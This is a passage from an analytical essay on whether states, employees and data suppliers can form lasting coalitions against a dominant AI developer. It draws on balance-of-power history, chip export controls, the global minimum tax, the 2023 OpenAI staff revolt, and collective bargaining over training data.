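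The trust that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors could check the founders, but its beneficiaries can't vote for the trustees. Anthropic's seven founders could also dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). NPR puts the employees' combined shares at about $232 billion, roughly three times the value of the public benefit fund. Employees also have some influence because Anthropic still needs them to build its models.

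Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. They still have leverage over Anthropic because it needs their computers. A public fund with the same shares would collect the same dividends but lack that leverage, since Anthropic wouldn't need anything from it.

Musk responded to Anthropic's fund by promising to give every child in America one of his SpaceX shares in 2027. SpaceX owns his AI company, so this would give children a small stake in frontier AI. With 73 million children and a share price of $146, the gift would be worth about 0.5% of SpaceX. If every child's share carried one vote and all of them voted together, they would have about as much influence as Norway's fund had at Tesla.

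Most of these plans also apply only within the United States. Workers in Brazil or India could lose their wages to American AI without being eligible for a Trump Account or one of Musk's shares. Growiec and colleagues note that, for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether AI income goes to foreigners or to machines that act for themselves, because the country's people receive none of it either way. A foreign government could try to tax sales of American AI. In South Korea, Lee Jae-myung suggested before he became president in 2025 that the public should own 30% of any Korean company that grew to rival Nvidia, but this would work only if South Korea produced such a company.

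## Whether coalitions against a leader form and hold

Countries without a leading AI company could together demand guaranteed access to the leader's systems, a share of its profits or limits on what it does. In the voting game, weaker parties that stick together beat any leader with less than half the total strength. Over thousands of years, however, states facing stronger neighbours have often failed to stick together.

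### Forty state systems

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that no state can dominate the others for long, because they copy its methods and ally against it. He based this on Europe, where every attempt at lasting domination has failed. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) checked the claim against other places and periods. The eight case studies, collected in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India, China before its unification, Rome, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. In these cases, one power usually came to dominate.

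The book also surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), balance and imbalance of power were about equally common, and most systems moved towards domination by a single power. The economists Levine and Modica instead count years, and find that a dominant state ruled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, Egypt for 87% of 1,617 years and Persia for 84% of 1,201 years. These regions are best known for their empires, so a random sample of regions would probably show less domination.

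Domination can also be fairly mild. Korea and Vietnam paid tribute to China for centuries but kept their own kings. Kaufman and his co-editors define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and count a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it.

### Why the rivals lost

Stopping a conqueror helps every state it threatens, including those that don't join the fight. Suppose ten states face a leader and at least six must join to stop it. Each state loses 10 by joining and gains 50 if the leader fails, whether or not it joined. Its choice changes the outcome only if exactly five of the other nine join, so it should join only if it thinks the chance of that is above 20%. If each of the others is 50% likely to join, the chance that exactly five do is 25%. If each is 80% likely to join, that chance falls to 7%, and the state does better to stay out because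 the others will probably win without it. The chance is also 7% if each is 30% likely to join, and the state stays out because the coalition will probably fail even with its help.

A leader can make this problem worse by dealing with its opponents separately. Several Chinese states attacked Qin together in 318 BCE and lost. Qin later befriended distant states while it conquered nearby ones. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered the last six, which gave each other little help.

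States may also seek help against one rival from another that proves more dangerous. In 201 BCE Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome to help them against Macedon, which was closer. Rome defeated Macedon and within 60 years controlled Greece. A government that relies on American AI because it fears China, or on Chinese AI because it fears the United States, takes a similar risk. AI makes the threat harder to judge because outsiders may never have seen a developer's strongest system.

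Rivals were also often slow to learn. Kaufman and colleagues point out that reforms that strengthen a state usually take something from powerful people inside it, such as nobles, who resist. Slow learning should be less of an obstacle with AI, because followers have matched leading models within months. But an army that obtains a good model still has to reorganise itself, and its generals can resist that.

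The leader's ability to use what it conquers matters even more. Suppose a leader has 30 units of strength, seven rivals have 10 each, and the leader loses 5 units in each conquest. If it can use only 2 of the 10 units it takes each time, it has 21 units after three conquests, while the four remaining rivals have 40 combined. If it can use 9, it has 42, and the remaining rivals can no longer stop it even together. Assyria became better at using what it conquered. About a dozen kings checked its army at Qarqar in 853 BCE, but a century later it was turning defeated kingdoms into provinces under its own governors. Obedient AI systems could do the work of officials and guards, which would let a conqueror use far more of what it took.

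Wohlforth and colleagues also found domination more likely when no new powers entered from outside. In Europe, Russia and later the United States repeatedly helped restore the balance of power. The AI contest already covers the whole world, so help would have to come from a new developer or a country that had so far stayed out.

This record may not be a reliable forecast. According to Oxford University Press, lasting domination also required legitimacy, shared institutions and some restraint. Coalitions have also beaten leaders too strong for any member to defeat alone. Napoleon outlasted five coalitions before he lost most of an army in Russia in 1812. At Chaumont in March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to provide 150,000 soldiers and not to make a separate peace, and Britain paid the others £5 million. The money made it easier for them to afford to stay in the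 coalition, and each ally could see whether another had withdrawn its army.

### Who can cut off whose chips

Very few firms make the hardware that frontier AI needs, so several countries could in principle stop a leader from growing.

| Country | What it could withhold | What makes that difficult |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's chips, chip design software, parts for other countries' machines | Buyers look for substitutes, and Nvidia wants the sales |
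| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the most advanced circuits | The machines contain American parts |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chip manufacturing | Taiwan depends on American weapons |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory used with AI chips | It relies on American troops, and an American firm also makes the memory |
| China | Most of the world's refined rare earths | Other countries can open mines and refineries, though slowly |

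So far the leader, the United States, has organised the main chip coalition against its closest rival, China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Netherlands and Japan adopted similar rules for their own equipment, but these took effect only in the summer and autumn of 2023. Chinese firms bought machines while they could, and China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

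Detection of export control violations has been poor. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range wide enough to show how little was known. At the time, the responsible US agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Huawei also obtained chips from TSMC through intermediaries, and Gregory Allen at the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated the total at more than two million.

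Coalition members also want to sell to China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 there, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. China has also used its control over supplies as leverage. After it announced broad new limits on rare earth exports in October 2025, China and the US suspended their latest restrictions for a year.

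The controls appear to have slowed Chinese AI development without stopping it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The best Chinese models still trailed the leading models in November 2026, but nobody knows how close they would have been if Chinese developers had had unlimited chips.

An embargo against the United States would be much harder to organise, because the countries that could impose it depend on American protection. It would also work slowly, since chips that a developer has already installed keep running. If everyone else's computing power doubled every six months, a leader with four times as much would stay ahead for a year even if an embargo completely stopped its own computing power from growing. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, so a real embargo wouldn't stop that growth completely.

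### Pooling compute and bargaining for access

At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. He said that on AI they should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the largest cloud companies. They could avoid that choice by building their own systems or bargaining for access to others'.

The European Union has the largest plan to pool computing power. In 2025 it proposed putting €20 billion towards up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Anthropic alone spends that much on computing in roughly half a year. Europe could still follow at a distance. If staying a year behind costs 9% of what the leader spends, it would cost $3.6 billion now for a leader spending $40 billion. But if the leader's spending keeps quadrupling each year, staying a year behind will cost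 over $14 billion next year.

Airbus shows that countries pooling their resources can catch a leader if they have enough time. France and Germany founded it in 1970, Spain and Britain joined later, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. A coalition that took 33 years to catch an AI leader would probably be too late to bargain with it.

Keeping access to American models is a more realistic aim. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could offer reliable supplies of machines, chemicals and memory in return for Washington's promise not to cut them off again, as it did in June 2026. The group could also threaten to withhold those supplies, but doing so would weaken its leverage. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept producing, found other suppliers and encouraged Korean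 firms to make the chemicals, so Japan had less leverage by the time it lifted the restrictions in 2023.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they earn them. Suppose a company makes $1 billion in profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring deductions, it owes another $100 million. That country can collect the money first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates may collect it.

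This design largely removes the reward for staying out. A tax haven that refuses to raise its rate doesn't save the company any money and loses the revenue to another government. Ireland, long known for its 12.5% rate, adopted 15% for large companies in 2024. Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2025.

The United States, the largest economy, never adopted the 15% global minimum tax and won an exemption for its companies. In 2025 Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries that applied the system to American companies. Congress dropped the threat after the G7 countries agreed to exempt those companies from the rules that let governments collect the difference when profits are taxed below 15% elsewhere. In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption. A country can still charge an American company 15% on profits earned there,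 but if it doesn't, no other country may make up the difference under these rules. The US government argues that its own minimum taxes do a similar job.

A tax haven that wants to attract American companies therefore has a reason to cut its rate again. This is a serious problem for taxing AI capital, because most leading AI developers are American.

The minimum tax is also lowest on the kind of capital that automation would multiply. Once a transition period ends, companies can exclude profits equal to 5% of the value of their buildings and equipment in a country. For example, if a data centre worth $10 billion makes $1 billion in profit in a country with no profits tax, the company can exclude $500 million and pay 15% of the rest. That comes to $75 million, an effective rate of 7.5%. Governments wrote this exclusion so that the tax would catch profits that existed only on paper while protecting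 real factories. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the Emirates and other Gulf states, where much of the profit could qualify for the exclusion.

A coalition to tax AI capital could copy the rule that lets other countries collect the tax a haven doesn't. It would have to drop the exclusion for machines, tax the largest fortunes at much more than 15%, and either include the United States or accept a trade fight with it. The 2025 dispute suggests that most governments would avoid that fight.

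### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

Employees can form a coalition against their own company much faster than states can. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday morning about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back, and most of the rest soon joined them. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. OpenAI agreed late on Tuesday to bring Altman back, and most of the directors left.

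Many workers with skills that rivals want still lose disputes, but Microsoft made the OpenAI staff's threat to leave believable. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, had extensive rights to its technology, and offered a job to everyone who left. Employees therefore risked very little by signing, and each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign. Many also had shares they expected to sell in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive without Altman.

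These employees used their power to restore a chief executive whom the board was supposed to control. Workers who want to restrain their company have had less success. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 it fired around 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise on weapons.

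Automation will reduce researchers' leverage over their company unless they remain a bottleneck. Suppose every researcher at a leading company walked out and its AI continued only the share of research it already leads. If that share were about a quarter, Anthropic's own figure for August 2026, a rival four months behind would catch up in roughly five and a half months. If the AI could do 90% of the research alone, catching up would take 40 months, and the company could replace its staff long before then. The researchers could still damage the company by giving its methods to a competitor, but only if they had access to those methods and the competitor had enough chips.

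### Bargaining over what AI learns from

Journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users also supply information that developers need. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that these suppliers bargain as groups. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero even when it is very valuable. Most of the value then goes to whoever has the capital to exploit the information. At the extreme, Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect a "capital singularity", in which a few owners, or just one, control most money, information and market power.

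Suppose ten publishers hold the same facts, and a developer would gain $100 million from learning them. The developer needs only one archive, so the publishers undercut each other until the price is close to nothing. If they bargain together and split the gain evenly with the developer, each publisher gets $5 million. But the developer could offer one of them $6 million to sell separately, and the other nine would get nothing.

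To prevent this, Vincent and colleagues want trusted organisations to hold members' data and negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting for them. Members would also have to stop developers from getting the same material elsewhere. The main obstacle is competition law, because sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to declare such groups legal. They also call for better ways to measure how much each piece of data contributes to a model. Without these, members can't tell what price is fair and will struggle to prove that a developer used their work without permission.

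According to the proposal, regulation alone would fail because AI companies have too much political influence and countries find it hard to coordinate. But the plan also needs regulators to protect it from competition law, so the companies could use the same influence to lobby against it.

Authors and publishers obtained one large payment by suing rather than by withholding data. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay them $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. The payment is about 0.1% of Anthropic's value when it listed its shares, and it gave the authors no control over later models.

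People who produce text have little leverage over developers who have already copied it. They will lose more leverage as AI systems write their own practice problems with checkable answers. A model can't produce yesterday's election results or a patient's response to a new drug by reasoning alone, so people who collect new facts and keep them private will have leverage for longer. Such information is also useful for testing a developer's models because they haven't trained on it. Robots and sensors may eventually gather much of this information, and their owners will then have the leverage.

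### What separates the coalitions that worked

| Coalition | When it acted | Cost of joining | Could others spot a defector? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin's rivals | Mostly after Qin was ahead | War | Yes, but they couldn't punish one | Qin conquered them |
| Napoleon's enemies, 1813–14 | After he lost an army | War, partly paid for by Britain | Yes | Won |
| Chip controls on China | Before China could make its own | Lost sales | Often not | Slowed China |
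| Minimum tax | After decades of tax competition | Low for havens | Yes, from companies' tax filings | Havens joined, American firms got an exemption |
| OpenAI's staff | Within days | Low, with a job waiting | Yes, signatures were visible | Won |
| Authors and publishers | After developers had copied their work | Lost sales, legal costs | Often not | One large settlement |

The coalitions that won acted while their opponent still needed them or was already weakened. Someone also reduced the burden of joining, and members could see who had stayed in. A leader in AI would threaten all three conditions. Its advantage could grow while its rivals negotiated, it could offer each of them access to its best model in return for staying out, and a member that secretly accepted would be hard to catch. Six cases can't show which condition matters most, but a coalition that compensated its members and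 agreed on inspections in advance would start from a better position than most of these coalitions did.

A coalition would succeed against an AI leader if it made the leader accept terms it had refused, rather than terms it already wanted, and keep to them when they went against its interests. Suppose a group of middle powers obtained a guarantee that the United States would not cut off their access to American models. That guarantee would be tested when an American president next wanted to cut them off, or when the United States offered one member a better deal to abandon the others. If it survived both, and was still in force after the next generation of models, the group would have real power over the United States.
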